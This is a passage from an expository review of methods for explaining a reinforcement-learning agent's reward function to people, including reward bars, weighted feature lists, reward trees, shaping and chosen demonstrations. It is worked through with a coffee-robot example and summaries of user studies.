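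A partner who reads the bars as weights can even get the order of the weights wrong. In a corridor of 40 steps with one cell beside a person, the steps bar would be −40 and the people bar −4, although being beside a person counts four times as much as a step. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case in Pacman. The agent earned 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost, but it concentrated on the ordinary pills because the maze was full of them.

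The people bar in room A is zero whatever the weight on people. The laptop bar can also be zero. With a laptop weight of 10, the robot would turn back after a first step towards the laptop, so the bars for that step would be −10 for steps and zero for the laptop. The partner would conclude that the short route is two steps worse. That is correct for a robot that turns back, but the bars don't show that it would turn back because of the laptop. So the bars explain the trade-off between two actions in one state, and a different state may involve other features or other amounts of the same ones.

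### What people learn from reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent had to attack one quarter of the map each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. One group saw only the game and the score, while the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target and then saw what it did, with the explanation for their group. At the end they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers marked the descriptions to get a mental-model score.

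Only the group with both maps and bars scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). The researchers also compared everyone who saw bars, with or without maps, to everyone who didn't, and found a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

Reward bars and saliency maps helped people notice different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen saliency maps. Only eight people spotted a flaw in the agent's values, and all of them had seen reward bars. The flaw was that the agent predicted heavy losses from hurting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had learned its values while still making random moves.

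The marking scheme gave a quarter of the marks for each of four basic ideas, one of which was that the agent maximises its score. So a participant could do well without knowing how much the agent valued a friendly city compared with an enemy fort. Participants' predictions also didn't get more accurate over the 14 decisions, and on three of them the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. People with neither explanation used simple rules, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy, while some of those with both tried to take everything into account. The group with both explanations also took longer, and accounted for 63% of the cases in which someone ran out of time.

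Septon and colleagues asked participants more directly about objectives: which of two reward components an agent put first, or whether it was indifferent. Reward bars improved their answers both in a driving simulation (127 people) and in Pacman (159 people), but participants still had difficulty when the two rewards were similar in size. For a car that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, 44% of answers were right when people saw bars for ordinary moments, and 55% when they saw bars for moments chosen because the action mattered most. The researchers also trained the components separately, as in the method that Juozapaitis and colleagues criticise, so the bars may not have matched what the agents would do.

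Amitai and colleagues combined bars with their videos of two futures in the same driving simulation. In a study with 115 people, those who saw both got 64% of the comparisons right, against 45% for bars alone and 42% for videos alone. The reason may be the same as in room A, where the bar gives the total of 3, the video shows the two cells, and the partner needs both to find the weight.

### Can people name the goal?

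Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different reward functions. One earned reward for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for surviving, while the fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive. A hundred people saw scenes from the game with an explanation of an agent's decision and had to pick its goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each of the four kinds of explanation tested.

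| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent's decisions in a similar past situation | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 20.8% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% |

With the two explanations that covered only the next action, people identified the agent's goal only about as well as by guessing. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. With the description in words, more people correctly identified the agent trying to survive (46.5%), but they chose survival more than any other answer, whichever agent they saw.

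The forecast of rewards did little better overall, even though the reward was what people had to identify. It showed how large the rewards would be and when they would come, but not what they were for. About half the time, people identified the agent that was trying to die, perhaps because it was the only one with negative rewards. Their accuracy on the other three agents was close to chance. The video did best. It showed a stretch of behaviour instead of a single choice, which makes it more like the summaries of selected behaviour that some researchers use to convey a whole policy.

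People who felt surer were generally right more often only with the video. With saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, and about 24% of those were correct. Their ratings of how well they had understood an explanation didn't track their accuracy either.

Four questions per explanation is not many, and Towers and colleagues report that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing. The agents also sometimes played badly, which would make any goal harder to recognise. But participants chose from a list of four very different goals, while the coffee robot's partner has no list and has to tell a laptop weight of 1.5 from one of 10.

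## How can a reward function be stated in words or numbers?

Giving the coffee robot's partner the number is the easiest way to tell them that the laptop weight is 1.5 and not 10. Sanneman and Shah call this a feature-space explanation, which describes a reward function by its features and their relative weights. A policy-space explanation describes the same function through behaviour, such as the best route across a room. Sanneman and Shah also count reward bars as policy-space explanations, because each set of bars belongs to one action in one state.

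Feature-space explanations should work best when there are only a few features and people can interpret them. Policy-space explanations should do better when people can't interpret the features, or when it is hard to work out what behaviour the weights lead to.

A feature-space explanation can list the whole reward function, pick out part of it, or replace its features with broader concepts.

### The full list

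With only three weights, the robot can easily list them all. Suppose it now serves a whole office floor, which adds five weights and leaves those for steps, people and laptops unchanged. The table also shows how often each feature came up in ten trips.

| Feature | Penalty each time | Times in ten trips | Penalty over ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| Cell beside a person | 4 | 9 | 36 |
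| Cell beside a laptop | 1.5 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Cell on a rug | 0.5 | 16 | 8 |
| Cell with a loose cable | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Cell beside a printer | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Cell beside a dog | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cell with a door sill | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The first two columns give the full reward function. Sanneman and Shah call such a list the most direct and complete form, but warn that people may struggle to weigh many features at once. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), workload rose and understanding fell as the number of features grew.

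Even a full list of features and weights doesn't show how the robot's software decides whether a feature is present. For example, a six-step route might run straight past a laptop that fills one cell. A partner who thinks "beside" means sharing an edge counts one cell beside the laptop and calculates a total penalty of 7.5, so they expect the robot to prefer this route to an eight-step detour. If the software also counts cells that touch the laptop at a corner, it counts three cells and the penalty is 10.5. The robot then takes the detour, which the partner failed to predict despite knowing every weight.

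A complete list may also accurately describe a reward function that doesn't capture what its designer wanted. Booth (2024), in *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, found that experts often write such reward functions, even in a trivial setting. The experts also wrote them with a particular learning algorithm in mind, so some of the numbers may be there to help the agent learn. A teammate needs to know the robot's actual reward function, whatever its designer intended, but the designer still has to compare it with the intended objective.

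### Choosing a subset

A screen may have space for only a few features. To choose them, Sanneman and Shah planned to adapt a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016 for explaining classifiers. The method searches for the best subset to show within a fixed display limit.

Suppose the explanation can include only three features. It is better to choose them by multiplying each weight by how often the feature comes up, as in the last column of the table, and taking the three largest results. These are steps, people and laptops, which together make up 178.5 of the 199 penalty points, or about 90%. Choosing the three largest weights would instead give people, cables and dogs. Without steps, the partner couldn't even compare two empty corridors of different lengths.

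The missing 10% can still determine which route the robot takes. Suppose a cable lies across one cell of a six-step route, and the alternative is eight clear steps. The partner uses the three weights to calculate penalties of 6 and 8, and expects the robot to take the short route. The robot adds 3 for the cable, which raises the short route's penalty to 9, so it takes the longer route.

The rule has a worse flaw if the ten trips are the robot's own. A robot that avoids cables rarely crosses one, so cables add little to its total and the rule drops them. Ten trips through room A would give laptops a total of zero, even though the laptop is the only reason for the detour. It would be safer to include the routes the robot considered and rejected.

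The choice can also depend on the listener. Sanneman and Shah mention a technique that infers a person's reward function from their actions and then explains what seems to be missing from it. If a partner walks round people and laptops but leaves cables on the floor, the agent would explain how its reward function treats cables.

### Grouping features into concepts

An abstraction covers every feature but merges some of them. For the office, a designer might keep steps and define three concepts: electronics (laptops and printers), living things (people and dogs) and floor hazards (rugs, cables and door sills). Each concept then needs a weight. Sanneman and Shah propose to set the concepts in advance and find their weights by regression, which could choose the concept weights v that minimise this sum over a sample of states:

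Σ (R(s) − v · ψ(s))²

Here R(s) is the true reward and ψ(s) records which concepts are present. If no cell has more than one of the seven features other than steps, the best weight for a concept is the average penalty across all appearances of its members. The robot passed 15 laptop cells and 5 printer cells, with penalties totalling 25, so electronics get a weight of 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25. Living things get a weight of 3.8 and floor hazards 0.8, while steps keep their weight of 1.

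The partner now has four numbers instead of eight, but can't see the differences within a concept. If a printer replaces the laptop in room A, the partner adds two electronics cells to six steps, gets 8.5, and expects the robot to take the detour, which totals 8. The robot's own total for the short route is 7, so it goes past the printer. With the laptop, the same abstraction gives the right prediction.

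Other groupings would work better. For example, if the designer put people with cables, laptops with dogs and door sills, and rugs with printers, the weights would be about 3.8, 1.5 and 0.5, and the partner would predict both the cable route and the printer route correctly. But no common word covers laptops, dogs and door sills, so the partner would have to memorise the groups. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) generate groupings automatically in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. Sanneman stresses that an abstraction has to suit the domain, the context and the user.

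### Learning a reward as a tree

All three forms start from a list of features and weights. A robot that has learned its reward as a neural network has no such list. One workaround is to have the robot learn its reward in a readable form from the start.

A reward tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a state, with a score at the end of each branch, or leaf. For the original coffee robot, the first question could be whether the cell is beside a person. If it is, the score is −5. If not, the next question could be whether the cell is beside a laptop, with a score of −2.5 if it is and −1 if it isn't. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) describes such trees as falling between linear models, which can express too little, and neural networks, which are too complex to read.

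*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) represents the reward function as a tree, built from people's comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The algorithm first turns the comparisons into a score for each trajectory. It spreads that score evenly over the trajectory's time steps, because the comparisons don't identify which moments earned it, and averages the results within each leaf. Then it splits leaves wherever a split most reduces the error, for example at "distance to goal at least 1.16". Finally, it prunes the tree, which leaves fewer leaves but a somewhat worse fit. Each task took about 600 comparisons, or roughly an hour of human time.

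In one test, a simulated car had to reach a goal that moved between episodes. The car learned from comparisons by 62 people, but it sometimes drove straight ahead when the goal was behind it. The tree showed why. Its first two questions sensibly rewarded being close to the goal, but further down it penalised leaving a narrow corridor around the starting line, and inside the corridor it rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started out facing right, and most of the successful drives in the data had gone straight to a goal on that side, so the algorithm learned to reward a pattern common to those drives that wasn't part of the objective.

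*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) describes a problem that, unlike the car's, had not shown up in the agent's behaviour. The agent had to balance a pole on a cart and keep the cart within a stretch of track. In the training data the pole nearly always fell before the cart left the track, so the learned tree mostly tested the pole's angle and had no clear rule for the cart's position. An agent trained on the tree's most likely branch still scored a perfect 200 from the usual starting position. When it started near the end of the track, it averaged about 8, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward.

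A neural network trained on the same comparisons had the same flaw, but the researchers had to train an agent to find it. With the tree, they could see the flaw before training one. But they knew the data were biased, so they knew where to look. A missing question is harder to notice than a wrong one, especially for someone who doesn't have a list of what the reward should contain.

Kalra and Brown's trees are also not always faithful to the reward the agent learns from. Each question sends a state left or right with some probability, which makes the tree easier to train. The agent can then learn from a "soft" reward, averaged over all the leaves, or a "hard" one, taken from the most likely leaf. Only the hard reward traces back to a single path that a person can follow. In the Atari game Beam Rider, averaging over the middle half of the results, agents scored 95 with the soft reward, 64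 with the hard reward, and 255 with a neural network reward. A designer who picks the soft reward for its performance is showing people a tree that only approximates what the agent learned from.

Trees also get large quickly. A tree with four levels of questions worked well in a grid world of handwritten digits, but Kalra and Brown found the tree hard to interpret. If any combination of the office robot's seven features besides steps could occur in one cell, a tree would need 128 leaves to reproduce the eight weights exactly. Trees handle conditions more easily than weighted sums do. If laptops mattered only when the cup had no lid, the tree would need one more question, whereas a weighted sum would need a new feature.

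### Simplifying a reward before showing it

Potential-based shaping can make a reward function unreadable without changing the best behaviour. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use it in the opposite direction. They start with a reward function of any kind, including a neural network, and search for potentials Φ that make the shaped version as simple as possible. One of their measures of simplicity is sparsity, which means minimising the average of:

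|R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)|

Optimising for sparsity pushes most rewards towards zero, so a person has only a few to look at. Another measure, smoothness, penalises changes in reward from one move to the next. Jenner and Gleave don't claim that either measure captures interpretability, and they suggest showing people several versions of the reward function.

In a grid of 100 squares, Jenner and Gleave took a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and disguised it with shaping, in one case with random shaping. Their method recovered something close to the original. It did less well on rewards that software had learned from comparisons or demonstrations, which remained noisy and hard to read. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, the learned rewards became noticeably simpler but kept some noise. Jenner and Gleave think this noise accurately reflects errors in the learned reward, in which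 case a cleaner plot would have been misleading. They judged these results from plots and did not test readers.

A reward function simplified by shaping has the same optimal policy as the original, even if the way the world works changes. But shaping can affect how easily an algorithm learns, so an agent trained on the simplified version may still behave differently from one trained on the original. The concept weights for the office don't preserve the optimal policy, because regression fits a simpler function that is usually not equivalent to the original.

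Making a reward function sparse can also remove the information a person most needs. In room A, the shaped version with a single penalty at the fork is as sparse as any, but it doesn't indicate that there is a laptop. The original weights would be more useful to the partner.

### Code and sentences

Language models can now write reward functions as programs. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model examples of expert and random behaviour, and the model writes Python functions that score each state. The software keeps the functions that best separate expert states from the rest and returns them to the model for revision, along with the states they scored wrongly. An agent trains on the best function, and its trajectories become new examples that the next version should score low.

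The agent trains on the code itself, so the code necessarily describes the agent's reward accurately. To check whether it also matches the expert's goal, Sapora and colleagues tested the functions on examples that the model had not seen and measured how well agents trained on the code performed under the true reward. When GPT-4o wrote the code, agents in four simulated walking and hopping tasks reached between 77% and 97% of the score of agents trained on the true reward. But as with the detour in room A, a high score in a familiar environment is only weak evidence that the objective is right.

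These tests also don't show that people can read the code. Sapora and colleagues call it inherently interpretable, but their interpretability experiments tested whether the functions could be reused across tasks. By contrast, *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) describes the rewards from Eureka, a 2023 system in which a language model also writes reward functions, as useful but lacking interpretability. A reader may follow every line of a program and still not see which term will decide a route.

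Sentences are easier to read than numbers, but someone has to check that they match the reward. The robot built by Merker and colleagues fills a fixed template with the features its calculation flagged, so the sentence matches the calculation but doesn't include any weights. A language model working without a template might summarise the office robot's eight weights as "it keeps away from electronics", and the partner would be wrong about the printer again. One could check such a summary by asking people to predict routes from it alone and comparing their predictions with the robot's choices.

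### Names and units

Even an accurate statement of a reward function is useless to a reader who doesn't understand its features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still uses a weighted sum of features, which may come from a person, a learning algorithm or a language model. A feature learned by an algorithm may have no name. Kalra and Brown address this by ranking game scenes by how strongly a question in the tree sends them left, then showing the scenes at both ends of the ranking. In Beam Rider, this revealed that the tree gave no reward to scenes where the agent had just hit an enemy ship. The screen flashes yellow after a hit, as it does when the agent loses a life.

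The reader also has to know what each weight is measured in. Suppose a step of the coffee robot covers 50 centimetres. Its designer could state the penalty for distance in any of these units:

| Unit of distance | Weight on distance | Weight on a laptop cell | Weight on a person cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Centimetre | 0.02 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Metre | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Kilometre | 2,000 | 1.5 | 4 |

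The robot behaves identically in every row. The detour in room A has a penalty of 8 whether its length is given as 4 metres or 400 centimetres. But someone who ranks the features by weight would conclude that distance hardly matters if it is measured in centimetres, and that it matters far more than the other features if it is measured in kilometres.

*Asking Smarter Questions* limits the square root of the sum of the squared weights to 1. This caps their overall scale, but the weights still depend on the units. With distance in kilometres, scaling the weights to that limit would give distance a weight of almost 1 and people a weight of 0.002. Merker and colleagues have a similar problem when they look for features that vary widely across demonstrations, since a large variation for one feature may be normal for another. They compare each feature with simulated demonstrations in which it did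 or didn't matter.

Multiplying each weight by the typical amount of its feature, as in the last column of the office table, makes the units cancel. However, like reward bars, the results depend on the situation as well as the reward. For example, on a night when nobody is around, the total for people would be zero.

Comparing one feature with another avoids both difficulties. Passing through a cell beside a person counts as much as walking two extra metres, whichever row of the table the designer chose and however many people are in the office. The partner can also judge whether two metres is enough.

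## How can a reward function be shown through chosen behaviour?

The coffee robot could also teach its partner the weights by letting the partner watch it move. A route the partner happens to see may reveal very little, as the detour in room A did, but whoever sets up a demonstration can choose the room. The robot still takes the best route under its own reward function, so the task is to find rooms where the partner can infer the right weights from that route.

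*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) cites research in which people demonstrated a task differently when teaching it than when simply doing it.

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) intend such demonstrations only to give the partner enough sense of the reward function's trade-offs to predict what the robot will do in a new situation. The partner doesn't have to be able to write the function down.

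### A partner who works backwards

To choose a room, one has to predict what the partner will conclude from the route. Researchers usually model the partner as someone doing inverse reinforcement learning, who starts from the behaviour and works back to the reward. The partner has several possible weights in mind and a probability for each. After watching a route, they revise the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

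P(w | route) ∝ P(route | w) × P(w)

Here P(w) is the probability of a weight w before the demonstration, and P(route | w) is the chance that a robot with that weight would take the route. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the partner has to scale the results so that they add up to 1.

The chance of each route can come from the formula used earlier for a robot that sometimes makes mistakes. This is the noisy choice model:

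P(route | w) ∝ exp(−cost of the route under w)

This model can fit the coffee robot even though the robot never takes the route with the higher total penalty. Huang and colleagues point out that the same formula can describe an observer who isn't sure which route is best, watching a robot that always chooses the best one. Someone adding up penalties by eye could easily mistake a 9 for an 8.

Suppose the partner knows the other weights and thinks the laptop weight is equally likely to be 0.5, 1.5 or 10. They see the agent take the detour in room A and then the short route in room B.

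| Laptop weight | Before | Chance of the detour in room A | After room A | Chance of the short route in room B | After both rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 27% | 13% | 99% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 73% | 37% | 95% | 72% |
| 10 | 33% | almost 100% | 50% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

With a weight of 0.5, the short route in room A costs 7 and the detour 8, so the chance of the detour is e⁻⁸ ÷ (e⁻⁷ + e⁻⁸), or 27%. The chances of the detour under the three weights add up to 2, and dividing each by 2 gives the weights probabilities of 13%, 37% and 50%. The partner's best guess is now 10, which is wrong, but the robot's choice in room B corrects it. Under this model, a robot with a weight of 10 would make that choice only about once in 1.2 million trips, because it would cost 26 and the alternative 12.

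### Why a second room teaches more than a second trip

If the partner watched the detour in room A twice instead, the probabilities would be about 5%, 33% and 62%, and the true weight would have become less likely. After ten trips, the partner would be 96% sure that the weight was 10. Under the noisy model, a robot with a weight of 1.5 should sometimes walk past the laptop, so each further detour looks like evidence for a heavier weight.

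A partner who knew that the robot never chose the worse route would avoid this mistake. They would rule out 0.5 after the first trip and learn nothing from the later trips.

Room B is useful because the remaining weights lead to different routes there, and the weight the partner thinks most likely leads to the wrong one. In his thesis *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) argues that how much a demonstration teaches someone depends on what they already believe. Someone who had already ruled out a weight of 10 would learn almost nothing from room B, since robots with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 both take the short route there.

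After both rooms, the partner still gives a 28% chance to a weight of 0.5. A third room could reduce that doubt. Suppose its six-step route has two laptops beside it, making four laptop cells, while the detour takes ten steps. The total penalty for the route past the laptops is 8 with a weight of 0.5 and 12 with a weight of 1.5. The penalty for the detour is 10 with either weight, so if the robot takes it, the partner's probability for 1.5 rises to 95%.

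### Exact and approximate observers

The best choice of rooms depends on how precisely the partner reasons. An exact observer discards any weight under which the chosen route would not have been the best. As before, this observer learns from rooms A and B together that the laptop weight is between 1 and 3. A room C, with the usual short route and a ten-step detour, would lower the upper limit to 2.

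Brown and Niekum's method looks for the fewest demonstrations that teach an exact observer everything the robot's behaviour can reveal. It turns each possible demonstration into limits on the weights and removes the redundant ones. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most remaining limits. From these three rooms, it would choose A and C, because the limit "at most 2" makes "at most 3" redundant.

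The noisy observer learns less from room C than from room B. It would give the true weight a probability of 68% after rooms A and C, compared with 72% after A and B. With a weight of 1.5, the two routes in room C have total penalties of 9 and 10, so the observer might easily misjudge which is lower. In room B the penalties are further apart, at 9 and 12.

Huang and colleagues tested whether allowing for such imprecision helps real people. They simulated a self-driving car whose reward function weighed its distance from another car against things like acceleration, turning and reaching its goal. Their software could choose from 21,216 motorway scenes. When it assumed an exact observer, it chose only one scene, because every other set of weights it considered would have produced a different path there, though some of the differences were too small for a passenger to notice.

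The researchers compared this with five models of an approximate observer. Some discarded weights, but less readily than an exact observer would, while others only treated them as less likely. The models also differed in whether they measured the closeness of two paths by reward, position on the road, or general manoeuvre. After watching the chosen scenes, 161 people picked the path that matched the car's driving style in six new scenes and rated their confidence.

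The highest-scoring of the five models discarded a set of weights only if the best path under those weights looked clearly different from the one on screen. People taught with it did better than those taught for an exact observer (p = 0.025), although the researchers picked it for this comparison because of its high score. Models that compared rewards, like the formula used here for the coffee robot, scored lowest. However, the differences between the three ways of judging closeness could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

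People's scores depended on the mix of scenes they watched but were unrelated to the number of scenes (r = 0.03). People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to expect it to merge in front every time. They did worse on the manoeuvre they had not seen than people who had seen no merging at all.

Huang and colleagues therefore added scenes until every manoeuvre appeared. The best model then beat a random selection of scenes (p = 0.049, without correction for multiple comparisons), which it had not done without the added scenes (p = 0.23). For the coffee robot, rooms A and B happen to cover both manoeuvres, going round a laptop and going past one.

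### Lessons that get harder

A demonstration can be very informative and still be hard to learn from. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) measured how informative a demonstration is by the size of its behaviour equivalence class, the set of reward weights that would produce the same behaviour. A smaller set means that the demonstration reveals more about the reward function.

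In their first study, 54 people watched a few demonstrations in each of three grid games and then predicted the agent's route in new layouts. People who saw the most informative demonstrations, chosen by Brown and Niekum's method, gave the best route 61% of the time. The figure was 65% with moderately informative demonstrations and 67% with barely informative ones. These differences were not statistically significant, but their order was the opposite of what the theory predicts. People also rated the method's most informative demonstrations as the least informative.

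In a second study with 108 people, Lee and colleagues found that people learned no better from demonstrations that started easy and got harder than from the reverse order. They had expected the easy-to-hard order to work better. People who saw only highly informative demonstrations did best on the hardest tests, getting 46% correct, compared with 34% for those who went from easy to hard. Keeping the pictures simple and changing little from one to the next helped more, raising scores on the hardest tests from 31% to 45%.

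The results may have been weak because the software compared each demonstration with alternatives that wouldn't occur to a person. It generated an alternative by changing one action and then letting the robot follow its usual policy. In room B, that would mean a step towards the detour, a step back, and then the short route. This alternative passes the laptop just as often as the real route, so comparing the two gives no information about the laptop weight. A partner who has just watched room A would instead compare the short route with the complete detour, and that comparison puts an upper limit on the laptop weight.

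Lee, Admoni and Simmons corrected this in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their software samples reward weights that the person might currently think the agent has and works out the route each would produce. It then shows the demonstration that rules out as many of these weights as possible. In their example, a delivery robot first makes a two-step detour around some mud. The person may now think that it avoids mud however long the detour, so the robot next drives through mud where the detour would take four steps.

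The researchers tested the new selection on 212 people and found no significant difference overall. People who saw it scored 44% on hard tests, compared with 37% for the older method, but 83% on easy tests, compared with 90%. They also reported more mental effort. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first demonstrations may have been too far from what people expected.

### Summaries of important moments

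Some methods select demonstrations without modelling what the observer will infer. A policy summary shows an agent's behaviour in a small number of states, usually as short clips. In 2018, Amir and Amir proposed a way to choose these states, which Sanneman and Shah planned to use in their experiment. It ranks states by the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions, because a wrong action can lose the most reward where this gap is largest. The summary also needs to show different kinds of moments.

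This rule can leave out the moments that reveal the weights. Suppose the coffee robot is six steps from its goal in a clear corridor, and a step to the left would put it beside a colleague. Going straight on brings a total penalty of 6. Stepping left first would bring a penalty of at least 12, since it adds two steps and one cell beside a person. That gap of at least 6 is much larger than the gap of 1 at the fork in room A, so a summary with space for only one clip would show the robot going straight down the corridor.

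That clip reveals very little about the weight on people, because a robot with almost any such weight would go straight on. Under the noisy model, it would do so 99.8% of the time with the true weight of 4, and 92% of the time with a weight of 0.5. To teach the weight, one would show the robot passing a colleague to save five steps, then going round a colleague when the detour adds only three. In both cases the two routes differ in total reward by only 1, so the rule would rank these moments low.

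A summary of important moments still helps a teammate judge whether the robot acts sensibly when a lot is at stake. Choosing moments this way also made reward bars somewhat more helpful in the study by Septon and colleagues. But the moments that matter most to the agent are not always the most informative to an observer, and a summary can be designed to inform the observer instead. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a method that chooses demonstrations to suit the user's current beliefs about the reward. The method had worked in simulation, but the researchers had yet to try it on people.

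### Legible motion

So far the robot has always taken its best route, but it can also change its route to make its intention clearer. Sanneman and Shah take the term "legible" from Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, who in 2013 defined a legible trajectory as one that lets an observer confidently infer the robot's goal.

Suppose the coffee could be for either of two desks. Both are three cells ahead of the robot, one three cells to the left and the other three cells to the right, so each is six steps away. If the robot starts by going straight ahead, its partner can't tell which desk it is heading for. If it first steps to the right, the right-hand desk still takes six steps in total, but the left-hand desk would now take eight. Under the noisy model, a partner who began undecided would be 88% sure of the right-hand desk after this step, and 98% sure after a second step to the right.

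Turning early adds no distance here, but a clearer route is often longer. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes robots that give up some efficiency to make their goals clear, much as people exaggerate a movement to show a partner what they will do next. The same overview uses a Bayesian observer to infer both goals and the weights of a reward function. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) extends the idea to the example motions a robot shows when it asks a person questions. These motions can communicate the robot's current estimate of what the person wants.

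A robot that moves in a way that makes its goal clear can give a false impression of its reward function. Suppose it swings wide to show which desk it is heading for. If its partner assumes that it always takes the route with the highest reward, they may conclude that it was avoiding the rug in the middle of the room. The partner needs to know whether the robot is simply doing its task or also signalling its goal.

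In *Human-Centered Design of Robot Explanations*, Scalise started from people's responses instead of a formula. He looked at which demonstrations gave people the most accurate idea of a robot's objective and found that these demonstrations shared "critical points" along the route. The best way to use these points depended on whether the objective rewarded passing through particular places or only reaching the goal.

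### When the partner reasons differently

All these methods can fail if the partner sees the situation differently from how it is modelled. Suppose the partner thinks only one of the two laptop cells on the short route counts as "beside" the laptop. They would work out from room A that the laptop weight is at least 2, and from room B that it is at most 6. This range excludes the true weight of 1.5, even though they reasoned correctly from what they saw. They would still predict the robot's route correctly in rooms where they miscounted in the same way, so the mistake might go unnoticed for some time.

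The models also usually assume that the partner already knows which features matter. Huang and colleagues make this assumption, and Lee and colleagues told their participants what the features were. A partner without such a list may decide that the robot in room A was avoiding a rug under the laptop's table. Seeing more rooms with both a laptop and a rug would only strengthen that belief. The partner would need to see a room with a rug but no laptop, and software built on the assumption that they already know the features won't select a room for this purpose.

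Demonstrations are also harder to choose for a group. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* defines the teaching problem as finding the demonstration that takes the least effort and lets a learner recover a reward function with the right optimal policy. The solution assumes that the teacher knows how the learner reasons. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) shows that if learners differ enough from one another, there may be no single demonstration that works for all of them. A video that teaches one office worker the right reward weights could therefore mislead a colleague.

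Some people copy what the agent did in the most similar situation they remember, without inferring a reward. In the 2021 study by Lee and colleagues, two coders sorted 47 of the participants' comments about how they learned. One coder classed 25 as reasoning about rewards and 7 as imitation, and the other classed 27 and 9. The rest were unclear. The tutorials had introduced the features and explained that the score depended on them, which may have encouraged participants to think about rewards.

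An imitator who has seen the coffee robot in rooms A and B will have trouble with room C, where the detour takes ten steps. Ten is halfway between the eight steps in room A and the twelve in room B, so neither room is an obvious guide. A partner who has narrowed the weight to 0.5 or 1.5 will expect the short route, because it gives a higher reward with either weight.

### Checking what the partner has learned

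A teacher can discover such differences by testing the learner between demonstrations. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, keep a running estimate of the learner's beliefs as a large set of possible reward weights. Much as with the Bayesian partner above, a demonstration makes the weights that conflict with it less likely. A wrong answer on a test also changes the estimate, shifting it towards weights that would explain the mistake. The software then shows a demonstration aimed at that misunderstanding and tests the learner again.

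In a study with 204 people, one group saw only demonstrations chosen in advance. A second group also took tests and got feedback on their answers, and a third got extra demonstrations and tests aimed at their mistakes. The researchers kept the typical number of demonstrations and tests the same in all three groups. They measured regret, the reward a person's predicted route loses compared with the best route.

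| Teaching method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations chosen in advance | 0.42 |
| With tests and feedback | 0.29 |
| With tests, feedback and further teaching on mistakes | 0.24 |

The third group's regret was 43% lower than the first group's (p = 0.027), while the second group did not differ significantly from either. Most of the improvement came from the harder of two games, in which an agent had to decide whether a skateboard was worth fetching. People's ratings of how well they understood the agent did not differ between the groups, so the ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

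*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (dated May 2025, posted August 2026) adds deliberate mistakes to this kind of teaching. Its author, Rithika Narayan, borrowed the idea from mathematics lessons in which students explain and correct a wrong solution. She recruited 39 people to learn how two simulated robots behave: a taxi that delivers packages and a robot that can use a skateboard. Everyone saw the same demonstrations, practised on the same layouts and got feedback on wrong answers.

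People practised in one of three ways. Fourteen predicted the robot's route, and another 13 predicted it and explained their prediction. The other 12 saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the correct one. Narayan chose these wrong routes from common mistakes in the data that Lee and colleagues had collected. Everyone took a test immediately afterwards, and 30 of them returned for another one 24 to 36 hours later.

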